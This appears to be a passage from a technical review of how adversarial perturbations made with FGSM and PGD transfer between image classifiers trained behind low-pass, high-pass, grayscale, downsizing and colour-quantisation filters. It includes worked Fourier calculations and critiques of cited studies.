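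| Source network, attacked directly | Between the two groups from 10/255 upwards | Near 0% |

Under FGSM at 10, 15 and 20/255, the low-pass, 16-colour and downsizing networks therefore rank above the source network, and the grayscale and high-pass networks rank below it. At 5/255, at least one of the last two presumably still matched or beat the source network. The paper does not give a radius for the PGD figure of 62.39%, but it is probably 20/255, because the figure directly follows a result for that radius.

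A transferred attack can do more damage than a direct one partly because FGSM is a poor direct attack at large radii. Its single step can overshoot, as it did in the two-pixel example, so the source network kept some accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD. A filtered network may also have had low accuracy before any attack. High-pass images, for example, lack most of the coarse structure. The text gives no clean accuracy for the individual filtered networks, so we can't tell how many of their errors the attack caused.

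The comparison also lacks a second ResNet18 trained on unfiltered images, which would show how much transfer is lost merely because the target is a different network. That loss was probably small. In the VGG11 tests by Ravikumar and colleagues, most PGD examples transferred even at 8/255, so an unfiltered target would probably have lost most of its accuracy at 20/255. If so, most of the protection in the low-pass, 16-colour and downsizing networks came from the filters.

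The grayscale and high-pass filters were clearly poor defences against this attack, but without a noise control we can't tell how much of the damage was due to transfer.

### How far the results generalise

The experiment used one dataset, one network design and one strength of each filter. A milder blur or a palette of 60 colours might protect less, and a stronger high-pass filter might behave differently. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so small differences between filters, such as those among the best three, may be due to chance. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and it mentions no public code. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the five-filter comparison.

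The closest work to such a comparison is a slightly earlier master's thesis, *The Dimension Effect on Adversarial Learning Phenomena* (Leibovitz, 2020). Leibovitz trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images filtered in nine ways, most of them at several strengths, and tested these networks on FGSM examples made on the original network. Colour quantisation and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the patterns that vary most across the training images, gave the best results. At a radius of 0.04 (about 10/255), the original network had an accuracy of 28%, and the network trained on images with 20 colours had 58%. At 0.08 (about 20/255), the original network had 16%, and the best filtered network had 46%.

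Blurring and downsizing also helped at every strength tested, up to radii of 0.3 or more. Filters that keep only edges, which are severe high-pass filters, were the weakest. This broadly matches the ranking by Li and colleagues. Colour quantisation helped with every palette from 3 to 60 colours. Leibovitz found similar results on a second dataset of 150 × 150 pixel photographs of landscapes and buildings, where quantising to 20 colours raised accuracy from 25.4% to 60.5% at a radius of 0.07.

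The two studies got different results on how bad high-pass filtering is. Leibovitz's edge-filtered networks did worse than the original network at very small radii but slightly better at moderate ones, up to about 0.1 or 0.2. Li and colleagues' high-pass network was already worse than the source at 10/255 (about 0.04). The studies used different filters and different networks. Leibovitz's gradient filters also remove colour, and his original network classified only 68% of clean images correctly. The thesis has no network trained on plain grayscale images, so it can't confirm the grayscale result.

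Another weakness of the thesis is that its printed code appears to save the attacked images as JPEG files, and JPEG compression can remove part of a perturbation before any filter is applied. This may be why attacks with a radius of 0.01 lowered the original network's accuracy only from 68.3% to 67.0%.

*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that the choice of transformation matters on a harder task. The study trained 22 networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and gave each network a different transformation. It then attacked an undefended network of the same design, using only images that this network classified correctly when clean, and tested the 22 networks on the results. Under a weak iterative attack with a Euclidean limit, their error rates ranged from 13% to 35%. Under the strongest version of the same attack, they ranged from 28% to 86%. The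 transformations' protection therefore differed most when the perturbation was large.

### Predicting transfer from random noise

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which filters would protect a network without running an attack. They defined the sensitivity of a filter ζ to a disturbance δ as

r(x, δ) = ‖ζ(x + δ) − ζ(x)‖₂,

which is the Euclidean length of the difference that remains after filtering. They added random noise of up to 20/255 to 100 test images, measured r for each filter on each image, and computed the Pearson correlation between the values for every pair of filters. This correlation is 1 when two sensitivities rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. For unfiltered images, r is simply the length of the noise.

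The correlation with the unfiltered images was 0.90 for the high-pass filter and 0.47 for grayscale. For 16 colours and the low-pass filter it was 0.13 and 0.30, apparently in that order. The 16-colour and low-pass filters had a correlation of only 0.02 with each other, so Li and colleagues chose them for a combined defence. Downsizing correlated strongly with the low-pass filter, so they inferred that the same adversarial examples would probably fool both networks.

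They concluded that adversarial examples made on the source network would transfer easily to the high-pass and grayscale networks, and the attacks confirmed this. But the test covered only five filters, so even if the correlations were unrelated to transfer, the two most vulnerable filters would have the two highest correlations one time in ten.

### The Lipschitz argument

The theoretical case for the measure starts from the Lipschitz constant L of a network. If an input moves by a distance d, the network's list of scores moves by at most L·d. Let Δ be the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. To change the prediction, a perturbation has to close this lead. For a given total movement of the scores, the fastest way is to lower the correct score and raise a rival's by the same amount, which closes the lead by √2 times that movement. The prediction therefore cannot change as long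 as

‖δ‖ < R, where R = Δ / (√2 · L).

Li and colleagues apply this to two networks behind different filters. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be what each network receives of the same perturbation after filtering. If the perturbation fools both networks, then ‖δ₁‖ is at least R₁ and ‖δ₂‖ is at least R₂, so the product of the lengths is at least R₁·R₂. It follows that the perturbation cannot fool both if

‖δ₁‖ · ‖δ₂‖ < R₁ · R₂.

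They then treat the two lengths as random and consider the average of their product. With means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, this average is

E[r₁r₂] = μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂.

Li and colleagues assume that r has the same distribution for every filter, so the means and standard deviations are fixed and only the correlation ρ differs from pair to pair. A lower ρ gives a smaller average product, and they infer that this makes one perturbation less likely to fool both networks.

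### Problems with the argument

The inequality for the product is correct, but it adds nothing in the transfer setting. In that setting the perturbation has already fooled the source network, so ‖δ₁‖ is at least R₁. The product can then be below R₁·R₂ only if ‖δ₂‖ is below R₂, which alone guarantees that the filtered network's prediction stays the same. The guarantee therefore depends on the perturbation's length after filtering relative to R₂, which a correlation between two filters doesn't measure.

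The assumption of identical distributions also fails for these filters, which can be checked with a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the noise changes each pixel value independently by a uniformly random amount between −20/255 and +20/255. The typical length of the noise after a linear filter, and its correlation with the unfiltered length, can then be calculated from the filter alone. For simplicity, the Fourier filters in the table have sharp edges, and the share of patterns they keep was chosen to make the high-pass correlation 0.90.

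| Filter | Typical length of the noise | Calculated correlation | Correlation reported by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1 | |
| High-pass, keeping the finest 91% of patterns | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Low-pass, keeping the coarsest 91% of patterns | 2.4 | 0.90 | |
| Grayscale, BT.601 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.63 | 0.34 | |
| Low-pass, keeping the coarsest 9% of patterns | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 (mask width not given) |

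The calculated value for grayscale almost equals the measured one, which suggests that Li and colleagues used roughly this kind of noise. The typical lengths range from 0.63 to 2.5, so the sensitivities are far from identically distributed.

The calculation also shows that the correlation has little effect on the average product. For any one filter, the length of the noise hardly varies from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 0.8% of the mean without a filter and 1.7% with the grayscale filter. Raising the correlation between the two lengths from 0 to 1 would therefore increase E[r₁r₂] by only about 0.014%. Nearly all the difference between filters is in the mean lengths, which the argument assumes are equal.

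Comparing the means instead would not solve the problem, because a retrained network's Lipschitz constant can grow to offset the filter, as in the halved-contrast example. Li and colleagues don't report their networks' Lipschitz constants or score leads, so we can't tell from their experiment how close any network was to its guaranteed limit.

A more basic weakness is that r doesn't reflect which patterns a filter keeps. For a Fourier filter of any shape, the calculated correlation depends only on how many patterns the filter keeps and how strongly, because random noise contains coarse and fine patterns in equal strength. In the table, the high-pass and low-pass filters that keep 91% of the patterns therefore have the same correlation. The high-pass filter scored 0.90 because it was mild, and an equally mild low-pass filter would have scored the same. The measure therefore can't predict any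 difference in transfer between the two kinds of filter at equal strength.

Li and colleagues decided against comparing directions because the gradient of a filtered network depends on the network as well as the filter. That is true, and it is also why size alone is not enough. For a linear filter, the rise in the loss is, to first order, ‖g‖ · ‖Wδ‖ · cos φ, and r is only the middle factor. They could have measured the other two, since they had already trained the networks.

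Random noise is also a poor substitute for an adversarial perturbation, whose pattern depends on the source network. The measure fails for FGSM because every perturbation at a given radius has the same length, apart from small differences where a pixel value is already near its limit. Without a filter, r would then be constant, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

Later work on groups of networks uses correlations more closely related to the attack. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) relates a group's vulnerability to the correlation between its members' gradient vectors, which accounts for direction. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) derives bounds for a majority vote from the correlation between the members' errors on perturbed images. Li and colleagues could have calculated this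 second correlation from their transfer tests, since it depends only on which images each network misclassified and requires no assumption about filters or Lipschitz constants.

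## Why does a low-pass filter weaken transfer while a high-pass filter lets it through?

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the low-pass network withstood transferred attacks fairly well, while the high-pass network did worse than the source network under FGSM. The main reason is that a network can classify most photographs from a small share of coarse patterns, but a perturbation made on an ordinary convolutional network usually spreads over both coarse and fine patterns. A low-pass filter can therefore remove much of the perturbation while keeping most of what the network needs to classify the image, whereas a high-pass filter removes very little of the perturbation.

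### Spatial frequency and Fourier masks

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image. A sky that gradually grows lighter from left to right has a low frequency, and fur or gravel has a high one. In an image 32 pixels wide, the highest-frequency pattern switches between light and dark at every pixel, so it repeats 16 times.

The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies and records the strength of each. Take an invented row of four pixels, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). It is the sum of three parts:

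- a constant, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with frequency 0
- a wave that repeats once, (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0)
- a wave that repeats twice, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)

A Fourier filter computes these parts, multiplies each by a number from a list called a mask, and adds up the results. If the mask holds only ones and zeros, the filter either keeps each part unchanged or removes it. A low-pass filter that removes the fastest wave leaves (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5), in which some of the bright pixel's brightness has spread to its neighbours. A high-pass filter that keeps only the fastest wave leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which no longer contains the overall brightness.

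A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 such patterns for each colour, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Bernhard and colleagues arrange them in a square grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle. Their low-pass filter at setting i keeps the central square of 2i × 2i patterns, and their high-pass filter keeps the rest. When i is small, the low-pass filter therefore removes most of the patterns, while the high-pass filter removes only a few.

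### How much of a perturbation survives

The squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. In the four-pixel row they are 1.00, 0.08 and 0.04, and their sum, 1.12, equals 0.8² + 3 × 0.4². If a perturbation has the same strength in all 1,024 patterns, a filter that keeps a share p of the patterns keeps a share p of the squared length, and so √p of the length itself. For the central square this is

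√( (2i)² / 32² ) = 2i / 32,

and for the matching high-pass filter it is √(1 − (2i/32)²). The table gives calculated values for this idealised perturbation.

| Setting i | Patterns in the central square | Length left by the low-pass filter | Length left by the high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 of 1,024 | 12.5% | 99% |
| 4 | 64 | 25% | 97% |
| 8 | 256 | 50% | 87% |
| 12 | 576 | 75% | 66% |

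An FGSM perturbation with a radius of 8/255 has a length of about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. At i = 4, the part that reaches the low-pass network would have a length of 0.43, compared with 1.68 for the high-pass network.

Real perturbations come close to this on CIFAR-10. Bernhard and colleagues found a fairly even spectrum for perturbations made on their regular network, the one trained on unfiltered images, and so did Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. However, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks lean towards high frequencies, while those of networks trained on ImageNet, or its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, lean towards low and middle ones. On CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter would then leave less of the perturbation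 than the table suggests, and on ImageNet it would leave more.

The sign step in FGSM and PGD may explain part of the disagreement over CIFAR-10, since Maiya and colleagues analysed gradients and the other two papers analysed finished perturbations. Taking the sign turns smooth changes in the gradient into abrupt jumps, which contain high frequencies even where the gradient has none, so it tends to even out the spectrum. If the gradient resembles coarse random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, a calculation shows that at least 2/π (about 64%) of the signed gradient's squared length stays at the original frequencies, and the rest can move to others.

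The damage a perturbation does in a given band also depends on more than its length there. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, made PGD perturbations on ordinary ResNet18 networks, filtered only the perturbations, and added the result to clean images. On CIFAR-10, the fine part did more damage than a coarse part with the same number of patterns, while the coarse part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Removing fine patterns should therefore help most on CIFAR-10, the dataset that Li and colleagues used.

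### What each filter costs the network

A filter also removes patterns that the network uses, so its benefit depends on whether the perturbation or the image loses more. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) report the clean accuracies needed for this comparison in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*. They retrained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet images that kept only the frequencies inside or outside a circle. For a 224 × 224 image, the circle's radius can be up to about 159, which reaches the corners of the frequency grid. An ordinary MobileNetV1 scored about 73% on unfiltered images.

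The accuracies below are their measurements. The lengths are calculated for an evenly spread perturbation, as before.

| Radius of the circle | Low-pass: length left | Low-pass: clean accuracy | High-pass: length left | High-pass: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12% | 58.6% | 99% | 71.5% |
| 25 | 20% | 66.5% | 98% | 70.6% |
| 45 | 36% | 70.6% | 93% | 68.1% |
| 65 | 51% | 72.1% | 86% | 65.2% |
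| 105 | 83% | 72.9% | 56% | 55.8% |

A low-pass filter with a radius of 45 removes almost two thirds of the perturbation's length and lowers the network's accuracy by less than 3 points. A high-pass filter needs a radius of 105 to remove even 44%, which lowers accuracy by about 17 points. The real gap on ImageNet is probably smaller, because perturbations there tend towards lower frequencies.

The trade-off is similar on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on low-pass images with i = 8, which halves the length of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies. It scored 91.5% on filtered test images, against 94.4% for an ordinary ResNet18 on unfiltered ones. The ordinary network scored only 46.7% on the filtered images, so most of its drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

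The low-pass filter has to stay in place after retraining. Zhang and colleagues attacked their low-pass networks directly with a form of PGD aimed at the frequencies absent from training, and the accuracy of the network trained with a filter radius of 15 fell from 58.6% to 0%. They conclude that such networks are not robust to frequencies they have never seen, although the attack's sign step also put some of the perturbation into frequencies the filter keeps. Bernhard and colleagues found that low-pass training on CIFAR-10 made networks less sensitive to fine noise, but they did not optimise that noise to fool the network.

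### Transfer in both directions

Bernhard and colleagues tested whether these differences affect transfer. They used a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) for CIFAR-10, a VGG-style network for SVHN, and a MobileNetV2 for the ten-class ImageNet subset, which has 3,000 training images per class. For each dataset, they trained one regular network and several low-pass and high-pass networks with different values of i.

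Bernhard and colleagues used DIM, a variant of PGD that randomly resizes the image before computing the gradient, which discourages perturbations that work only on the source network. They ran it for 40 steps within a radius of 0.03, just under 8/255, with a 0.8 probability of resizing at each step. They attacked the filtered networks with examples made on the regular network, and the regular network with examples made on the filtered ones.

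| Source | Target | As the filter became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Low-pass | Transfer fell |
| Low-pass | Regular | Transfer fell |
| Regular | High-pass | The target's accuracy stayed almost constant, at about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on the ImageNet subset |
| High-pass | Regular | Transfer fell |

The pattern was much the same on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing.

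The length calculation accounts for the first row, because a stronger low-pass filter lets less of the perturbation through. It can't account for the second row, where the target is the regular network, which receives the whole perturbation unfiltered. The perturbation's direction must have become less harmful to that network. The spectra support this explanation. A perturbation made on the low-pass network with i = 6 lay mostly in the low frequencies, so much of the evidence the regular network uses was unchanged. Bernhard and colleagues infer that the features shared by regular and low-pass networks are mostly robust ones.

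### Why high-pass networks are easy targets but poor sources

An invented linear example reproduces all four rows. Suppose the regular network's score for the correct class is the sum of coarse evidence, worth 2.5, and fine evidence, worth 2.0. The score is then 4.5, and the network makes an error when it falls below zero. The low-pass network has only the coarse evidence, and the high-pass network has only the fine evidence.

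Suppose the attacker's perturbation has a fixed Euclidean length. A perturbation made only of coarse patterns lowers the coarse evidence by 3, and one made only of fine patterns lowers the fine evidence by 4. The best attack on the regular network combines a coarse component 3/5 as long as the whole perturbation with a fine component 4/5 as long (the squares of these fractions add up to 1). It lowers the coarse evidence by 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 and the fine evidence by 4 × 4/5 = 3.2.

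| Source of the attack | Loss of coarse evidence | Loss of fine evidence | Regular network's score | Low-pass network's score | High-pass network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Regular | 1.8 | 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Low-pass | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| High-pass | 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

The regular network's attack fools the high-pass network but not the low-pass one, and neither filtered network's attack fools the regular network. The high-pass network's attack does more damage to the regular network (4.0) than the regular network's attack does to the high-pass network (3.2). The high-pass network's attack still fails because the regular network starts with a lead of 4.5 and keeps all its coarse evidence, while the high-pass network starts with a lead of only 2.0. The asymmetry therefore comes from the lengths of the gradients and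 the sizes of the leads.

Real networks are not linear, and a retrained network may use the remaining patterns differently, but one result from the ImageNet subset fits the explanation. Transfer from high-pass networks to the regular one was already poor at i = 5, where the filter removes only 100 of 50,176 patterns, or 0.2%. If the regular network relies heavily on those few patterns, an attack that leaves them unchanged would also leave the correct class's score well ahead. Part of the drop may come from training the networks separately. A comparison with a second network trained on unfiltered images would have shown whether it does.

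### Errors that high-pass networks make anyway

Severe high-pass filtering lowers clean accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell faster on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, because the useful information in house numbers is mostly in the low frequencies. Accuracy under attack was about 20% on SVHN and 10% on CIFAR-10, so the SVHN figure probably overstates transfer more than the CIFAR-10 figure does.

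For mild filters, reduced clean accuracy explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy on adversarial images. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network behind a high-pass filter that removed 63 of the 1,024 patterns, about as many as at i = 4, though the removed patterns formed a cross rather than a square. The network classified 93.8% of clean images correctly, against 96.3% for an ordinary network. If the mild high-pass networks of Bernhard and colleagues were similarly accurate on clean images, the perturbation caused nearly all of their fall to 10% accuracy.

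For severe filters, transfer can weaken even when the line in the transfer results is flat. If clean accuracy falls as the filter tightens while accuracy under attack stays the same, the attack lowers the network's accuracy by fewer points. This matters most for the ImageNet subset, where half of the attacked images were still classified correctly.

Fragility is the other possible cause of errors. In tests by Yin and colleagues, the high-pass network scored 54% on images with shot noise (the random grain of a photograph taken in poor light), compared with 68% for an ordinary network and 74% for a low-pass network. The noise was not matched in size to any attack, so these figures can't replace the noise control described earlier. They do suggest that fragility causes more errors in high-pass networks than in low-pass ones.

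### Is an adversarial perturbation just high-frequency noise?

The even spectra are evidence against the common belief that a low-pass filter weakens transfer because adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, which blurring removes. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for ordinary networks contain more high frequencies than natural images, which are concentrated at low frequencies. This may have encouraged the belief, but perturbations for a network trained on adversarial examples had a low-frequency spectrum much like that of natural images.

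Yin and colleagues also added single wave patterns of fixed length to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest. An attacker should therefore easily find harmful coarse patterns, so Yin and colleagues don't expect JPEG compression, or any other method that removes fine detail, to withstand a worst-case attack.

The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation follows the frequencies the network has learned to use. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations for their low-pass networks were concentrated in the low frequencies, and on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet the square outline of the filter was visible in the spectrum. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) likewise reports that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

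Maiya and colleagues attribute the belief partly to early experiments with blurring and JPEG compression, most of which used CIFAR-10. To show how unusual that dataset is, they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training and then tested on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks trained on larger images evidently rely more on coarse patterns, which gives an attacker more to exploit in the frequencies that a low-pass filter keeps.

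Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested attacks of this kind on ImageNet. They used an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, and restricted the perturbation to a chosen band of frequencies. The low-frequency version kept the coarsest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 patterns, or 18%, and did better than versions that kept the same number of high-frequency, mid-frequency or randomly chosen patterns.

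The main targets were an adversarially trained network and the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which put a preprocessing step, such as median smoothing (a kind of blur), in front of that network. Low-frequency perturbations from other networks fooled all of these targets much more often than unrestricted ones did, and the four preprocessing steps added almost no protection. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between ordinary networks. The low-frequency perturbations were also visible to people at the radius used, 16/255.

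On CIFAR-10, the restriction only weakened the attack. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the coarsest 8 × 8 patterns of each perturbation, the success rate of direct attacks on an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% to 37.0%, and that of attacks from another adversarially trained network fell from 38.1% to 25.4%. Attacks from an ordinary network succeeded 14.4% of the time with or without the restriction, barely more than the target's 12.9% error rate on clean images, so these results are weak evidence about whether the coarse part of a perturbation transfers.

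None of these targets had been trained on filtered images. The ImageNet results show that a perturbation designed for low frequencies can survive blurring, but they don't show that an ordinary FGSM or PGD perturbation will. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Bernhard and colleagues, the attacker did not try to favour coarse patterns, and the low-pass filter removed much of the perturbation.

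It is less certain how much that waste weakens transfer. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process both images and text, cites earlier analysis reporting that the part of a gradient specific to the source network lies mainly in the high frequencies. If that also holds for classifiers trained on filtered images, part of what a low-pass filter removes would not have transferred anyway, so the drop in the perturbation's length overstates how much the filter protects the network.

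### When the source is a transformer

All the networks in the two filtering experiments were convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, and it may rely on different frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both types of network with PGD at a radius of 8/255. They then passed the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples through low-pass filters of varying strength and fed them back to the network they were made for.

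Under a severe low-pass filter, convolutional networks scored almost the same on adversarial images as on clean ones, so the coarse part of the perturbation did almost no harm. As the filter let in finer patterns, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers scored 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on clean ones even when only low frequencies remained. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

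Other findings are partly consistent with this. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that transformers learn fewer high-frequency features and are less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) used an attack that shifts the positions of an image's waves. The resulting changes were mostly high-frequency for a ResNet50 and mostly low-frequency for the other models compared.

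*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports nearly the opposite. Its DeepFool perturbations covered almost the whole spectrum for a transformer but stayed near the low frequencies for a ResNet-50. The choice of attack and dataset may explain some of the conflict. Even perturbations that an attacker has deliberately smoothed can keep many fine patterns. In *TESSER* (2025), 45–47% of the energy in such perturbations, made on transformers, still lay outside the low-frequency band, though the paper measures energy on a logarithmic scale, which makes weak patterns count for more.

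If Chen and colleagues are right, a low-pass filter should protect less against a transformer's perturbations. Suppose, for illustration, that the central square at i = 8 holds 60% of a perturbation's squared length, instead of the 25% it holds for an even perturbation. The low-pass filter would then leave 77% of the length rather than 50%, and the high-pass filter 63% rather than 87%, so the low-pass filter would leave more of the perturbation than the high-pass filter.

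Chen and colleagues tested each example on the network it was made for, so we don't know from their work whether the surviving part would fool a convolutional network behind the filter. Two results suggest that it could. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks transferred much better from a transformer, ViT-B/16, to the convolutional Inception-v3 than in the other direction. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) used convolutional networks to produce mainly low-frequency perturbations, which transferred well to both types of network and were harder for purification defences to remove. This also fits the claim in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the high frequencies hold most of what is specific to one source. A direct test would repeat the experiment of Bernhard and colleagues with a transformer as the regular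 network and convolutional networks behind the filters.

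## What do grayscale, downsizing and colour quantisation do to a perturbation?

Downsizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it works much like a low-pass filter. Grayscale mixes the colours within each pixel and doesn't change the spatial pattern. The effect of colour quantisation is harder to predict, because it can erase a perturbation in one part of an image and double it in another.

### Grayscale

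With the weights that Li and colleagues used, the brightness of a pixel is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

Grayscale conversion takes a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values, so a perturbation changes the brightness by the same weighted sum of its changes to those values. FGSM changes each value by +ε or −ε, so there are four cases in which green goes up. The four cases in which green goes down are the same with every sign reversed.

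| Red | Green | Blue | Change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | ε |
| + | + | − | 0.77ε |
| − | + | + | 0.40ε |
| − | + | − | 0.17ε |

A perturbation with equal signs in all three channels therefore keeps its full size. If the signs are unrelated, the four cases are equally common, and the typical change (the root mean square) is

ε · √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) = 0.67ε.

In the earlier calculation, grayscale noise had only 39% of its unfiltered length, partly because a grayscale image has a third as many values. The 67% figure compares the noise per value, which is fairer because the image's own brightness pattern loses values in the same way.

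Green has more weight than red and blue together, so FGSM moves a pixel's brightness in the same direction as its green value. Grayscale therefore can't fully cancel an FGSM perturbation, except at pixels where a colour value is already at its limit. PGD can change a value by less than ε, so its changes to different channels can cancel. For example, +0.5ε in green and −0.98ε in red leave the brightness almost unchanged.

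Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel with the same weighted sum of its own three colour channels. Stripes that have the same sign in all three channels keep their position, width and strength. A network trained on grayscale images has to rely on shape, texture and brightness. An ordinary network probably uses many of the same features, so an attack on those features can transfer.

A transferred attack can raise a grayscale network's loss even if it has the correct sign in only some colours. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises with the brightness of one pixel. To first order, a direct FGSM attack moves all three colours in the same direction and raises the loss by ε|g|. If a transferred attack has the correct sign in green and random signs in red and blue, the random parts cancel on average and the loss rises by 0.587ε|g|, more than half the direct attack's effect.

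Real perturbations may do better than that if their red, green and blue changes tend to have the same sign. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) provides weak evidence that they do. It split 10,000 ImageNet images, and adversarial examples made from them, into brightness and two colour-difference channels. Brightness varied about as strongly as red, green or blue, and the colour differences varied much less. If a perturbation's signs were unrelated across red, green and blue, a calculation gives all three new channels similar strengths, at 67%, 62% and 66% of the original size. If the signs were equal, the colour differences would be zero. However, the paper's measurements combine images and perturbations, and photographs alone would produce the same weak colour differences because their colour channels usually rise and fall together.

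Grayscale removes colour changes that leave brightness the same. If an ordinary network treats blue water as evidence for a ship, part of the perturbation may make the water less blue without changing its brightness, and that part has no effect on a grayscale network. But the grayscale network can't use that colour evidence either, so the correct class may start with a smaller lead over the others. This could help explain why Li and colleagues' grayscale network did worse under FGSM than the source network.

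### Downsizing

The simplest way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average. If a perturbation adds +ε or −ε to the four pixels at random, there are 16 equally likely combinations of signs. In 6 of them the changes cancel, in 8 the average changes by ε/2, and in 2 it changes by ε. The typical change is ε/2, so averaging halves independent pixel noise. It removes a checkerboard of single pixels completely but does not weaken a pattern that is constant over each block.

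A Fourier low-pass filter that keeps the coarsest 16 × 16 of 32 × 32 patterns also halves an evenly spread perturbation. But averaging weakens patterns gradually rather than cutting them off at a sharp limit. The fine patterns it fails to remove turn into coarser ones, because an image 16 pixels wide can't show a wave that repeats more than 8 times. This effect is known as aliasing.

If a perturbation changes four neighbouring pixels in a row by (ε, −ε, ε, −ε), keeping every second pixel leaves (ε, ε), so fine stripes become a uniform brightening. Averaging the pixels in pairs gives (0, 0) instead. When a 32 × 32 image is halved to 16 × 16, a wave that repeats 12 times across the original repeats 4 times across the smaller image, and its strength depends on the downsizing method. The table gives calculated values for this reduction.

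| Method | Independent noise left | Strength left in a wave repeating 4 times | Strength left in a wave repeating 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every second pixel in each direction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average each 2 × 2 block | 50% | 92% | 38% |
| Weighted average over 4 × 4 pixels | 31% | 79% | 6% |

"Bilinear downsizing" can refer to three different filters. Ordinary bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from the four original pixels nearest to a sampling point. If the point lies in the middle of a 2 × 2 block, the four weights are equal and the result is the block average. Some software places the point exactly on one pixel, which then gets all the weight, so halving the image keeps only every second pixel in each direction. Other software averages over a wider area when it shrinks an image, to reduce aliasing. Two experiments with "bilinear downsizing" can therefore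 preserve very different amounts of the same perturbation.

When an evenly spread perturbation is block-averaged, about a third of the squared length that remains comes from fine patterns that aliasing has turned into coarse ones. It is unclear how much harm these do. They may act like random noise, because the attacker chose them to mislead a network that receives them as fine patterns. But the training images are aliased in the same way, so a network can learn to recognise aliased texture, and an attack on the original texture might then partly carry over.

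Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial examples to fit another network's input also reduced transfer, though they do not say by how much. The resized images had the size that the target normally receives, unlike the images in most tests of filters without retraining, so unfamiliar input is an unlikely cause of the drop.

Interpolation alone could weaken the attack considerably. When ordinary bilinear interpolation shrinks an image from 299 to 224 pixels across, the sampling points cover the full range of positions between pixels, and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel typically keeps two thirds of its amplitude. Enlarging from 224 to 299 has the same effect. The remaining perturbation also changes scale, so a pattern three pixels wide on the source network reaches the target at a different width.

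Su and colleagues instead cropped the images from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 pixels. This kept only 56% of each image's area, so some of the target's errors may come from the missing part.

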